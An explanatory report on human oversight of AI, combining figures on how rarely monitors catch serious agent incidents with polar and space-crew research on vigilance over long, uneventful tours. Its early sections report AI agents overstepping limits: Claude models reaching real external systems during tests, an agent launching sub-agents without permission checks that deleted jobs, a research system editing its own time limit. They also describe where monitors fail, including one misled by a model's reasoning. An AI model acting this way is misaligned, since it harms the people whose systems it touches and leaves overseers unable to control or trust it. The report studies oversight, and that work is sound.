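# Keeping Human Overseers Alert During Long, Uneventful AI Deployments

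## Who watches AI systems, and how often does anything serious happen?

A human overseer monitors an AI system and intervenes, or raises the alarm, when it goes wrong. Some overseers are paid specialists, and many are ordinary users who click "approve" on a screen. The need for them has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that take a goal in plain words, break it into steps, and carry out the steps by running code, changing files or operating websites. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that developers cannot list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. Somebody therefore has to watch while it runs or check afterwards what it did.

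Overseers watch for serious events, meaning failures or harmful actions by the AI system, but most of the time they see nothing wrong. The base rate is the share of watched actions or cases that are serious events. If an overseer checks 50 cases each working day, a serious event turns up about once a month at a base rate of one in a thousand. At one in a million, the overseer would wait around 80 years.

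In 2026, "overseeing AI" usually means doing one of four jobs. The jobs differ in what the overseer sees, how fast it arrives and how much the overseer can do about it.

### Company staff who review flagged activity

AI companies use their own agents for research and coding, and they run very large numbers of tests on new models. Each run leaves a transcript, also called a trajectory, of what the model wrote and did. There are too many transcripts for staff to read them all, so other AI models read them first and pass whatever looks suspicious to human reviewers.

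*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, monitors its internal AI traffic. It draws on the company's own 186-page report for February to July 2026. Two automatic monitors check the traffic after the fact. One covers all of the extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups. The other covers a quarter of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of the other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A further filter then removes false alarms, and researchers read the remaining trajectories, about 50 a week.

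Fifty trajectories a week is not many, though each can hold a day or more of an agent's work. The agent has usually finished by the time a researcher opens the trajectory, so the researcher can report what happened, start an investigation or get a gap closed, but cannot stop the action. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

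The figure of 50 describes a workload and doesn't show how many of those trajectories were serious. The most informative published count comes from a search Anthropic made in 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a batch of transcripts, in which staff later found a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and logs. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as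 severe.

Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, the rate is one in 2.3 million. In the original 141,000, three incidents make one in 47,000. The base rate for nearly the same events varies by a factor of more than two thousand, depending on what counts as a case. The relevant denominator for an overseer is the number of cases they see, which a good filter can make far smaller than the total.

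These rates do not carry over to ordinary customer use, because they come from testing and training, and in all four incidents the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released versions. The rate can be far higher when a test provokes the behavior. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times with internet access deliberately open and the normal safeguards removed. According to ai.rud.is, ten of those runs, about one in twelve, led to action against real targets on the internet.

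The low figures may also understate how often serious events happen. The search of 481 million transcripts looked only for agents reaching real outside systems, and other kinds of serious event occur. In one case in the risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. None of this was monitored. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and without a record, the company could not confirm its view that the deletion was a mistake. According to the blog, the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic where only a 0.2% sample of calls reaches the monitor.

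A monitor can miss an incident even when it reads the right transcript. When Anthropic tested a new set of after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, they caught all but the most worrying one. They missed it because the model's written reasoning described its environment as a simulation, and the monitor relied on that description.

Serious incidents can also go unnoticed for months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic from members of the US Congress, Rep. Casar's office said the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and came to light only after the company extended its search in August. For more than half a year, the people responsible saw an uneventful record even though a serious incident had already happened.

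### Users who approve an agent's actions

The second job belongs to whoever is using the agent. Mitchell and colleagues stress that this person is trying to get work done while also judging whether each step is safe. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around the model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a yes or no. Between checkpoints, the user may see plans, reasoning, commands and file changes arrive faster than anyone can properly read them.

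When OpenAI launched its agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that the product would ask permission before consequential actions and that they could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Passi and Singh (2026) quote that promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, but argue that a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Their evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where closer review of some results that looked complete showed that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

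A newer arrangement puts an automatic monitor between the agent and the user. In the one OpenAI describes for long-running sessions, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who looks at what happened and lets the session continue if the alarm was false. The user no longer has to follow every step, but must judge a stopped session after perhaps hours of doing something else.

Published figures on overseeing AI systems mostly measure activity. jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises an Anthropic study of agent autonomy, reports that 73% of the actions agents took through the company's public API had a human in the loop, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most emails to customers are harmless, and some reversible actions do damage before anyone reverses them, so 0.8% is neither the rate of serious incidents nor an upper limit on it.

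Anthropic found that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session with Claude Code, its coding agent, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. An intervention can be anything from changing one's mind about the task to preventing a disaster, but the decline still matters for alertness. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent more easily and find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. People who face repeated approval prompts may also stop reading what they approve.

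It is not always obvious what counts as serious. Passi and Singh describe an AI system that Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate scientific research. The system was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit, but when they ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. This is of little concern in a test, but on a shared machine with a budget it might be the kind of behaviour an overseer is there to catch.

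### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

A safety driver sits in a self-driving test car, watches the road and the car's behaviour, and steers or brakes if something goes wrong. The scene changes continuously, and the driver may have a second or two to act. Remote supervisors typically watch camera views from a control centre and respond when a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, such as a blocked lane. They often give the car guidance while its software continues to steer. Their work comes in bursts, and one person may deal with several cars in turn.

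Public statistics on driverless cars don't directly measure how often safety drivers or remote supervisors face a serious event. Crash rates per mile leave out the crashes that a supervisor prevented. For years California required companies testing these cars to report disengagements, when the automated driving switched off or the driver took over, but a cautious driver takes over many times when nothing bad would have followed. The rate of serious events for a safety driver therefore lies somewhere between the crash rate and the disengagement rate. For a remote supervisor, it makes more sense to count serious events per call for help than per mile.

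### Staff assigned to oversight under Article 14

The European Union's AI Act creates a fourth job, overseeing "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes AI for purposes such as hiring, education and border control, and AI in certain regulated products. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, which develops the system, must build in oversight measures where feasible or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

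Most of the article concerns what the overseer must be in a position to do. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
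- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

Remote biometric identification picks people out by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration, border and asylum uses. Under Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers should also have the necessary competence, training and authority.

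Article 14 does not limit how long a person can monitor a system at a stretch or how many cases they can handle. The pace depends on the system. A recruiter may go through a ranked list in an afternoon, while a border officer sees matches as travellers arrive. A single base rate of failures for the whole category would not mean much either, because some failures go unnoticed. A halted machine is easy to recognise as a failure, but an unfair ranking of job applicants looks like any other ranking on the screen, and an overseer may approve it without anyone knowing.

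These rules do not bind anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to the regulated products in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

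### The watch and the tour

An overseer's alertness can fail on two time scales. The shorter is a watch, one unbroken period of monitoring that lasts minutes or hours. Even a keen, well-trained overseer in the first week of the job may miss a signal near the end of a long watch. The longer is a tour, the weeks, months or years that a person stays in the same monitoring post. By the eighth month of a tour, an overseer may have come to expect that nothing will happen, even if they begin every watch fresh.

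In Anthropic's figures, the four incidents fell between January and July 2026, when roughly 1,500 trajectories would have reached human reviewers at 50 a week. On the generous assumption that all four were among them, the base rate in the queue would have been about one in 375, far higher than one in 120 million. A reviewer who read ten trajectories in a watch would still have found nothing serious in more than 97 watches out of 100, and the entire team would have had four chances to catch something in seven months. A lapse within a watch matters only if it coincides with one of those four, whereas a habit of skimming that sets in over a tour would put the team at risk of missing every later one.

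In the laboratory, experimenters can study a single watch directly by sitting a volunteer in front of a screen for two hours. A tour of many months is much harder to reproduce, and AI oversight is too young to have a long record of its own, so researchers turn to polar stations and space crews for evidence. In an Antarctic winter-over, a small group stays at a station through the months when it is cut off from the outside world. In Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars that ended in 2011, six men lived for 520 days in a sealed set of modules in Moscow. Such crews follow a fixed routine for many months and rarely face emergencies, but missing one could kill them. Psychologists have tested many of these crews repeatedly with the same reaction-time tasks and questionnaires, so slow changes in a person may show up in the data.

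## Do isolated crews think and react worse as the months pass?

Ten months in the same monitoring post might make a person slower and less accurate, apart from any tiredness at the end of a watch. Researchers have looked for such a decline at polar stations, in simulated spacecraft and on the International Space Station, and in most of these places the crew's average test score held steady or rose. In Mars-500, though, one man made more errors than the other five combined, and two teams that scanned the brains of Antarctic crews found that some brain regions had shrunk.

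### Mars-500

Russia's Institute for Biomedical Problems ran the simulation from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. The crew were three Russians, a Frenchman, an Italian-Colombian and a Chinese astronaut trainer, all engineers or doctors aged 27 to 38. They had trained together before the hatch closed. They worked five days a week on maintenance, exercise and scientific experiments, and occasionally handled simulated emergencies. Halfway through, three of them landed on a mock Martian surface. From day 54 to day 470, their messages to mission control were delayed as they would be from deep space, by more than 12 minutes at the farthest point.

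Basner, Dinges and colleagues, in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis*, tracked the crew's alertness with the Psychomotor Vigilance Test. The person watches a red box on a laptop screen. A yellow counter appears at random intervals of two to five seconds, and the person presses the space bar as fast as possible. The press stops the counter, which then shows the reaction time in milliseconds. A response of 355 milliseconds or longer counts as a lapse. A press before the counter appears, or less than 130 milliseconds after, counts as a false start.

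The standard test lasts ten minutes. The Mars-500 researchers used a three-minute version, partly so that the crew would keep taking it. One day a week, each man took the test after waking and again in the evening. The six men completed all 888 tests scheduled over 74 weeks.

The crew as a whole did not become less alert. Average response speed improved, and lapses, which were already rare, became rarer in the second half of the mission. The men were also sleeping longer by then, which Basner and colleagues think probably helped. False starts were more common in the third quarter than in the first, so total errors were no lower at the end, at 1.41 per test in both the first and the last 130 days.

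The figures for individual men differ greatly from that average. The table gives errors per three-minute test, counting lapses and false starts together. The researchers identify the men only by letter to protect their privacy.

| Crew member | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 | Whole mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| b | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
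| c | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| d | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| e | 1.17 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| f | 4.78 | 6.11 | 6.39 | 5.03 | 5.59 |

A companion paper by Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, attributes 64% of the lapses and 48% of the false starts to crew member f. He had increasing trouble falling asleep as the mission went on. His wrist monitor recorded an average of 6.54 hours of sleep a day, the least of anyone in the crew. The true figure was probably nearer six hours, because the monitors overestimated sleep by about 26 minutes a night when the researchers checked them against laboratory recordings. A laptop camera filmed every test, and of the 51 videos in which a man's eyelids showed signs of sleepiness, 39 were of f. He also seems to have known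 that something was wrong, since he reported difficulty after 38 of his 148 tests, while the others did so after fewer than 2% of theirs.

Lack of sleep is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit his results perfectly. In laboratory studies, people who sleep six hours or less night after night make more and more errors on this test. His error rate, however, was already four times that of the next-worst man in the first quarter. It fell back towards its first-quarter level at the end, when he was still sleeping less than he had at the start. All 888 tests took place during the mission, so we don't know how he would have scored beforehand.

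Without f, the crew averages between 0.64 and 0.83 errors per test in every quarter. Including him roughly doubles the average, but it barely changes over time because he did badly from the start. A manager who looked only for a decline in the crew's scores would not have noticed that one man in six was missing signals throughout.

### Other crews

Results from Antarctic crews have mostly been similar. In *Cognitive performance during prolonged periods in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2020), Connaboy, Sinnott and colleagues tested people at coastal and inland stations once a month for five months. Scores improved on a set of thinking tests designed for astronauts and on a task in which people judge which actions a situation allows. Sustained attention, measured with the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, changed little.

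Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau, is a harsher place for such a study. It stands more than 3,200 metres above sea level, so the crew are short of oxygen all year, and the sun does not rise from early May to early August. In *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016) expected attention to worsen there, mainly in winter. They tested 13 men about every six weeks in 2011 and analysed six rounds of results. Depending on the task, 9 to 11 of the men had usable data.

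In one task the men listened to tones and pressed a button to show whether each was short or long, while ignoring occasional changes in pitch. Their average reaction time to the ordinary tones fell from 615 milliseconds in the first round to 582 in the sixth, with no loss of accuracy. They also got faster at the other task, in which they reported which way an arrow pointed when the arrows on either side of it might point the opposite way. Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp showed no significant change in the later brain responses, which the researchers had expected isolation and thin air to disturb.

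Barkaszi and colleagues attributed the faster reactions to practice. But practice could also hide a small decline, because a crew that gets slightly less sharp over the winter can still have flat or rising scores if it improves with each repetition. The team could not separate the two effects because they had no scores from before the expedition and no comparison group doing the same tasks at home. They still thought it more likely that the winter had done no harm, since other studies had shown that tasks like theirs are sensitive to poor sleep and lack of oxygen.

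Abeln, MacDonald-Nethercott and colleagues (2015), in *Exercise in Isolation*, also found no significant change in thinking skills at Concordia, but this is weak confirmation because they tested the same crew in the same winter. Of the 13 men who volunteered, eight completed the study, four who exercised a lot and four who did not. Every six weeks they played three commercial brain-training games, which tested reaction speed, mental arithmetic and memory for patterns. Scores rose by about 32%, which the team attributed to learning, but the rise was not statistically significant. Groups of four are too small to detect much. The follow-up test comparing one round with another could not have reached the team's significance threshold even if all four men in a group had got worse.

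*Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* (Dev, Khader and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest group, 25 astronauts who took a set of ten short tests once before launch, twice during the flight and twice after landing. Their performance showed no systematic decline. On the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, their reactions were half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) slower about a month after launch than before it. Near the end of the flight, their scores no longer differed significantly from the pre-launch scores. If months of confinement were wearing the astronauts down, they should have done worse on the later test.

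Other skills took longer to recover. The astronauts were slower throughout the flight at matching symbols to digits and remembering a sequence of patterns, and they were still slow on the pattern task a month after landing. Their accuracy on both tasks did not decline. Dev and colleagues also counted low scores, defined as at least 1.5 standard deviations below the group's pre-launch average. These made up 11.8% of all scores during and after flight, and 20.2% of speed scores on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test. About 7% of scores would be that low in a normal distribution, although the researchers see no sign that astronauts have more low scores than other healthy groups. With only two test sessions in six months, the study could easily miss a decline lasting two weeks.

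*Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction* (Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues, 2020) reports on 32 astronaut-like volunteers in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a two-storey mock spacecraft in Houston. They lived there in eight crews of four, on missions of one or two weeks, and took the same kind of tests as the astronauts every day. They became faster on nearly all of the tests without losing accuracy, but Nasrini and colleagues warn that practice may have hidden some harm. Two weeks is also too short to show much about a tour.

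HERA is more useful for checking that the Psychomotor Vigilance Test can detect a sharp drop in alertness. Crews on the two-week missions had to stay awake for one whole night, and their responses on the test became slower and less accurate. The review *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures* reports that 72 hours of isolation alone had no significant effect on volunteers' working memory or attention, but that volunteers slowed down and made more mistakes when researchers also kept them awake. Together with the results from crew member f, these findings suggest that lost sleep is a more immediate threat to quick reactions than isolation.

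### Evidence of decline

One widely quotable figure seems to contradict all this, but it only counts how many publications reported a symptom. *Social isolation during COVID‐19 lockdown impairs cognitive function* (Ingram, Hand and Maciejewski, 2021) states that 63.6% of the studies in a review of Antarctic expeditions reported cognitive impairment. That review, *Psychological changes arising from an Antarctic stay* (Zimmer, Cabral and colleagues, 2013), tallied the symptoms reported in 44 publications from 2000 to 2010, and cognitive impairment came up in 28 of them.

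But 17 of the 44 publications were literature reviews, which may repeat one another's sources, and only seven were experiments. The figure shows that people who write about Antarctica often list poor concentration or memory among the problems of living there, not that nearly two-thirds of the studies that tested crews found a decline.

Some tests did find a decline. Ingram and colleagues cite an Antarctic crew of 26 whose scores clearly dropped only at the very end of their isolation, and a lone walker who deteriorated during 17 days in Australia's Simpson Desert and then recovered fully. Dev and colleagues describe NASA's study of identical twins, one of whom spent 340 days on the space station while the other stayed on Earth. The astronaut's accuracy in abstract reasoning was more than two standard deviations lower late in the flight than early in it. The largest declines came after landing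 and lasted up to six months. These results come from one person, who also had to cope with weightlessness and radiation, but few people have been tested in space for so long.

Ingram and colleagues studied people who had not been selected for an expedition. They gave 342 adults in Scotland online tests of attention, memory, learning and decision-making five times over 13 weeks, as the government eased its lockdown in 2020. Performance generally improved as people were allowed to see more of each other. Relief from isolation would produce this pattern, but so would practice, and the researchers had no scores from before the lockdown. They point out that people who lived alone improved at different times from people who shared a home, which simple practice does not explain. Without a group that took the same tests under normal conditions, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came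 from the easing.

The brain scans are harder to dismiss, because practice doesn't improve their results. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on people who took part in a 14-month Antarctic expedition at Neumayer station. According to the limbic, a medical news site, eight of them had scans, and the team compared the changes with those in matched people who had not gone. The expeditioners lost more volume in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where new nerve cells form. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation. Marazziti, Russomanno and colleagues (2026), in *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, put the loss at about 7% and add that the expeditioners' blood contained less of a protein that supports the growth of nerve cells.

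Accounts of how this affected the expeditioners' thinking differ slightly. Marazziti and colleagues describe declines in spatial processing and selective attention, the ability to focus on one thing and ignore others. A joint press release from Charité, the Berlin hospital where Stahn worked, describes smaller gains instead. People normally do better when they repeat a test, but expeditioners who had lost more of the dentate gyrus improved less. If that is right, an unchanged score in an Antarctic study could be a bad sign, because the crew should have improved with practice. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain*, Stahn urges caution because of the small number of participants, and a correlation across eight people could easily come out differently in another eight.

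In a larger 2025 study, Roalf and colleagues examined 25 people who wintered at Concordia and found that grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies, had decreased in several regions, including the hippocampus and the thalamus. According to the abstract, as quoted in a CIRES blog from Antarctica, every region except the thalamus had returned to its original volume after five months. *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments*, a 2026 review, adds that the changes were smaller in people who slept better and trained consistently.

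The exception may be relevant to alertness. In one of the 72-hour confinement studies, volunteers who went without sleep became less alert to things they saw, and their thalamus shrank. That study involved severe sleep loss, so it doesn't show that a winter at Concordia has the same effect. Most of the shrinkage at Concordia was temporary, but recovery five months later would come too late to help a crew member or an overseer do the job during the tour.

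Antarctic crews use the term "winter brain" for poor sleep, irritability, forgetfulness, absentmindedness and a glazed stare. The CIRES blogger, who was near the end of a winter there, blames loss of grey matter and low thyroid hormone, but the link from brain volume to these symptoms is the blogger's own inference. The symptoms are still common enough to have a name, and a reaction-time test would miss most of them, because someone can press a space bar within a third of a second and still forget what they read ten minutes earlier.

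### What a three-minute test can show

Mars-500 remains the best evidence that reactions can stay quick for well over a year. *Brains in space* reports that laboratory studies of confinement usually last less than 60 days, apart from Mars-500 and a more recent Russian series called SIRIUS. But Mars-500 had a crew of only six men. If one person in six does badly, the true proportion in a larger population could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to more than 60%, so a company with 30 overseers might have nobody like crew member f, or it might have a dozen.

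Practice is less of a concern in Mars-500 than at Concordia, since Basner and colleagues describe the learning effect on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test as negligible. There may still be a small effect, because the HERA volunteers became slightly faster and more accurate on the test over their short missions. However, they also reported feeling less tired as the days went by, which could explain the improvement.

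The people who took these tests were also unusual. Space agencies and polar programmes screen candidates medically and psychologically, and the candidates volunteer for isolation. The Mars-500 crew had careers and education like those of astronauts. People with less preparation might do worse, or they might do better if they could spend weekends at home. Despite the screening, one man on the Mars-500 crew had serious insomnia, though it may have developed only after he went inside.

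The largest gap is between taking a short test and keeping watch. A crew member in Mars-500 knew when a test was about to start, that it would last three minutes, and that a signal would appear every few seconds. He saw his reaction time after every press and a summary at the end. One man's tests over 17 months add up to about seven and a half hours, during which he responded to several thousand signals. The reviewers of flagged activity at Anthropic had at most four of the known serious incidents to catch in seven months, and nobody told them when to concentrate.

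The test therefore measures whether people can still pay attention when asked to, and after many months most evidently can. It does not measure whether they do so unasked, in the fifth hour of reading harmless transcripts. There is some evidence that the short test predicts performance on a longer job. In an earlier study, Basner and a colleague found that it predicted how much fatigue reduced people's performance at simulated luggage screening. But fatigue is only one reason people miss things. A well-rested overseer may skim a transcript because the last thousand were harmless, and would still get an excellent score on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test.

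The crews' willingness to keep taking the tests may be a better guide to what happens when nobody is making them concentrate. Abeln and colleagues chose brain-training games because, in their experience, people in long isolation lose the motivation to repeat standard tests and to stay alert while doing them. The Mars-500 crew completed every session. But when Barkaszi and colleagues ran their own tests at Concordia in 2011, so few of the men took part in the seventh round, planned for near the end of the stay, that its brain recordings had to be left out of the analysis.

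## What does monotony do to a crew over a long mission?

The Mars-500 crew's average test scores did not decline, but between tests the men moved less and rested more as the months went by. Their wrist monitors recorded movement and light every minute and captured 98% of the mission. Basner and colleagues used the movement readings to sort the minutes into sleep, active waking and waking rest (awake but hardly moving).

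### How the Mars-500 crew slowed down

Between the first 130 days and the last 130, active waking time fell by 7.0%, or 1.12 hours per man per day. The men spent about half of that time sleeping and the other half resting while awake. Sleep rose by 8.4% and waking rest by 50.4%. The increase in waking rest is so large partly because the men started with only about an hour of it a day. They also moved less vigorously when they were active. Activity dropped steeply in the first three months and then more gradually for about another year.

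Some of the later increase in sleep was probably healthy, because the crew had slept less than 6.8 hours a day in the first 40 days, when they were busiest. They also had less to do later, but they became less active on days off as well as on working days, so a lighter timetable can't fully explain the drop in activity.

Every week, the men also rated their workload and how they felt. Basner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 the most extreme.

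| Average rating | Days 1–130 | Days 131–260 | Days 261–390 | Days 391–520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 43.2 | 33.4 | 30.3 | 32.0 |
| Physical exhaustion | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Tiredness | 23.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Vigour | 49.8 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| Unhappiness | 18.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Stress | 12.4 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Depressive symptoms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

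The slowdown reversed in the last 20 days. The men spent more time active, moved more vigorously, and slept and rested less than in the previous four months, although neither their scheduled work nor their own workload ratings had gone up. Mission managers told the researchers that the crew were looking forward to getting out.

The evidence suggests that the crew's motivation fell more than their capacity did. If the men had lost the capacity to be active, they could hardly have recovered it in three weeks, in the same rooms and with the same work. They also felt less physically exhausted at the end of the mission than at the beginning. Crew member d was nearly twice as active as the others while awake, yet slept more than all but one of them. This evidence is indirect, since nobody tested whether the crew could do more in month 14. Other conditions had also changed by the time activity recovered.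 The delay on messages to mission control ended on day 470, and an experiment with extra blue light ended on day 499, although removing that light would not obviously make people more active.

A loss of motivation can be a problem for an overseer waiting for a rare failure, even though people can recover from it more readily than from a loss of capacity. They recover as soon as they have a reason to make an effort, but the overseer's reason is the failure itself, which they have to notice first. The Mars-500 crew, by contrast, knew the date the hatch would open.

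*During the Long Way to Mars* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2014) draws on a log kept by its first author, one of the six men on the mission. He recalled two or three enthusiastic months, followed by a low period that lifted as the simulated landing approached. The landing brought new and demanding tasks, such as mock spacewalks and driving a robot, which raised the crew's energy. The excitement also had a drawback, as the men slept slightly less and felt more tired in the weeks around the landing.

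Nothing new happened for four or five months after the landing. Most of the men lost interest in talking and shut themselves in their private cabins, and even new mail from outside did little to excite them. Their spirits improved when two or three months remained. Data from the wrist monitors are roughly consistent with this, since sleep and rest stopped increasing about two months before the end.

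### Drifting sleep and dim light

The body's internal clock makes people sleepy at night and alert by day. Without light to correct it each day, the clock runs slightly slow, with an average cycle of about 24.2 hours. Light late in the evening tends to push it later. The Mars-500 modules had no sunrise, and the crew controlled the lamps.

The lighting did little to keep the men's body clocks on schedule, because the fluorescent lamps gave off little of the blue light that affects the body clock most. The men's wrist monitors recorded less than 177 lux for 90% of their waking time, and the average during active waking fell from 105 lux in the first quarter of the mission to 78 in the last. An Antarctic station may keep its indoor lighting at 300 to 600 lux, although wrist readings are not directly comparable with that figure.

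Four of the men kept to a 24-hour day anyway, but crew member b's cycle of sleeping and waking averaged 24.98 hours. His bedtime moved nearly an hour later each day, passing through all 24 hours in about three and a half weeks, even though he joined the others for breakfast every morning. Basner and colleagues found that he had been staying up later under the room lights since the first month, which may have repeatedly delayed his body clock. Crew member a always slept at night but added a daytime nap, and his daytime sleep increased by half later in the mission.

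For a fifth of the mission, one of these two men was asleep while the rest of the crew were awake, or awake while the rest were asleep. Basner and colleagues counted both among those at risk of doing daytime tasks badly. But neither did badly on the reaction test, on which only crew member f's performance was impaired. The two men got plenty of sleep and took half of their tests after waking up, so the results are weak evidence of how crew member b would have done on a fixed daytime watch that fell in the middle of his night.

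In *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance*, Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) tested 51 people at different points in their internal daily cycle over about six months of winter at three Australian Antarctic stations. The volunteers kept sleep diaries. Once a month, they also collected their urine for 48 hours and took two short memory tests several times a day during that period. The researchers used the urine samples to work out when each person's melatonin peaked. The body releases this hormone at night, so its peak marks the middle of the biological night, regardless of clock time.

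The melatonin peak fell outside the person's sleep on 14% of the occasions researchers could check, and 34 of 50 people had at least one such mismatch. Those 34 slept an average of 6.1 hours when their sleep was misaligned with their body clock and 7.3 hours when it was aligned. People did worse on both memory tests during the biological night, and their performance declined the longer they had been awake.

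The most likely explanation is that people's internal clocks drifted later in winter while the working day still began at about eight in the morning. People felt most tired soon after getting up on days when their clocks ran especially late, but started well and tired towards the end of the day when their clocks ran early. Two people on the same watch could therefore be most tired at different hours.

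These problems also occur outside polar stations. *Brains in space* cites a finding from the International Space Station that astronauts' sleep was out of step with their body clocks on 20% of days and that they lost about an hour of sleep a night as a result. Having lamps at a station did not prevent the problem, but Sletten and colleagues point to earlier trials in which extra bright light, particularly in the morning, counteracted the delay.

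People don't always sleep longer in monotonous conditions, either. According to the review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, 63 people who wintered at the German station Neumayer slept steadily less over the year, while sleep duration did not change among 17 people at a Chinese station. A manager who watches only for oversleeping could miss people who are sleeping less.

### Winter-over syndrome and "psychological hibernation"

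Researchers call a cluster of complaints much like the crews' "winter brain", plus low mood and tension between people, winter-over syndrome. In the early 1980s, researchers also described a stranger state, the "Antarctic stare", in which a person drifts off, becomes markedly absent-minded and loses track of their surroundings.

Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, asked how people cope with such a winter. They studied two crews at Concordia, each for about ten months. Of the 27 volunteers, 24 were men, and nine had wintered in Antarctica before. Every month they filled in questionnaires about their feelings and about how often they used four ways of dealing with problems:

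- tackling the problem directly;
- relaxing or finding a distraction;
- avoiding the problem or waiting for it to pass;
- telling themselves that things could be worse.

They also rated their sleep each day for the first week of every month.

All four ways of coping became less common in midwinter, whereas the researchers had expected people to tackle problems less and avoid them more. Positive feelings, such as being alert, interested or enthusiastic, also dipped, while negative feelings stayed low throughout. The effect sizes for a fall followed by a rise were between 0.70 and 0.82 for the four ways of coping, 0.43 for positive feelings and 0.07 for negative feelings. If these figures are the usual measure for this kind of analysis, which runs from 0 to 1, the changes in coping were very large.

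Sandal and colleagues suggest that the crews had become indifferent or emotionally flat, a state they call psychological hibernation. They think it could be a healthy way to get through a hard winter. In comments quoted by ScienceAlert, Smith said that people who cannot control their conditions, but know that things will improve, may cut back their efforts to save energy. He added that someone in this state may be slow to react when conditions change. Slow reactions are less dangerous than they once were at modern stations, which protect their crews well, but an overseer's job is to react to changes.

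The study did not test reactions or any other kind of performance, though, and Sandal and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether hibernation makes people worse at handling emergencies. The results might also partly reflect people having fewer problems to cope with in midwinter, because the questionnaire measured how often they used each way of coping. That would not explain why their positive feelings dipped.

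The recovery was also uneven. Over the last five months, positive feelings tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.40 between the month and the score. Tackling problems directly showed almost no trend, with a correlation of 0.04. These figures suggest that people's enthusiasm was returning by the end of the stay, but their readiness to act on a problem had barely begun to recover.

Darkness, thyroid changes caused by the cold, and sheer time away have all been proposed as causes of winter-over syndrome. <br>

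At Concordia, the effect of midwinter is hard to separate from the effect of time on the mission, because both crews arrived in February and reached midwinter after the same number of months. Thin air is a further complication, but the altitude is the same all year, so it is a poor explanation for a midwinter dip. In *Living on the edge*, which reports 24 interviews with people back from polar stations, expeditions and mock Mars missions, the worst complaints about sleep came from Concordia.

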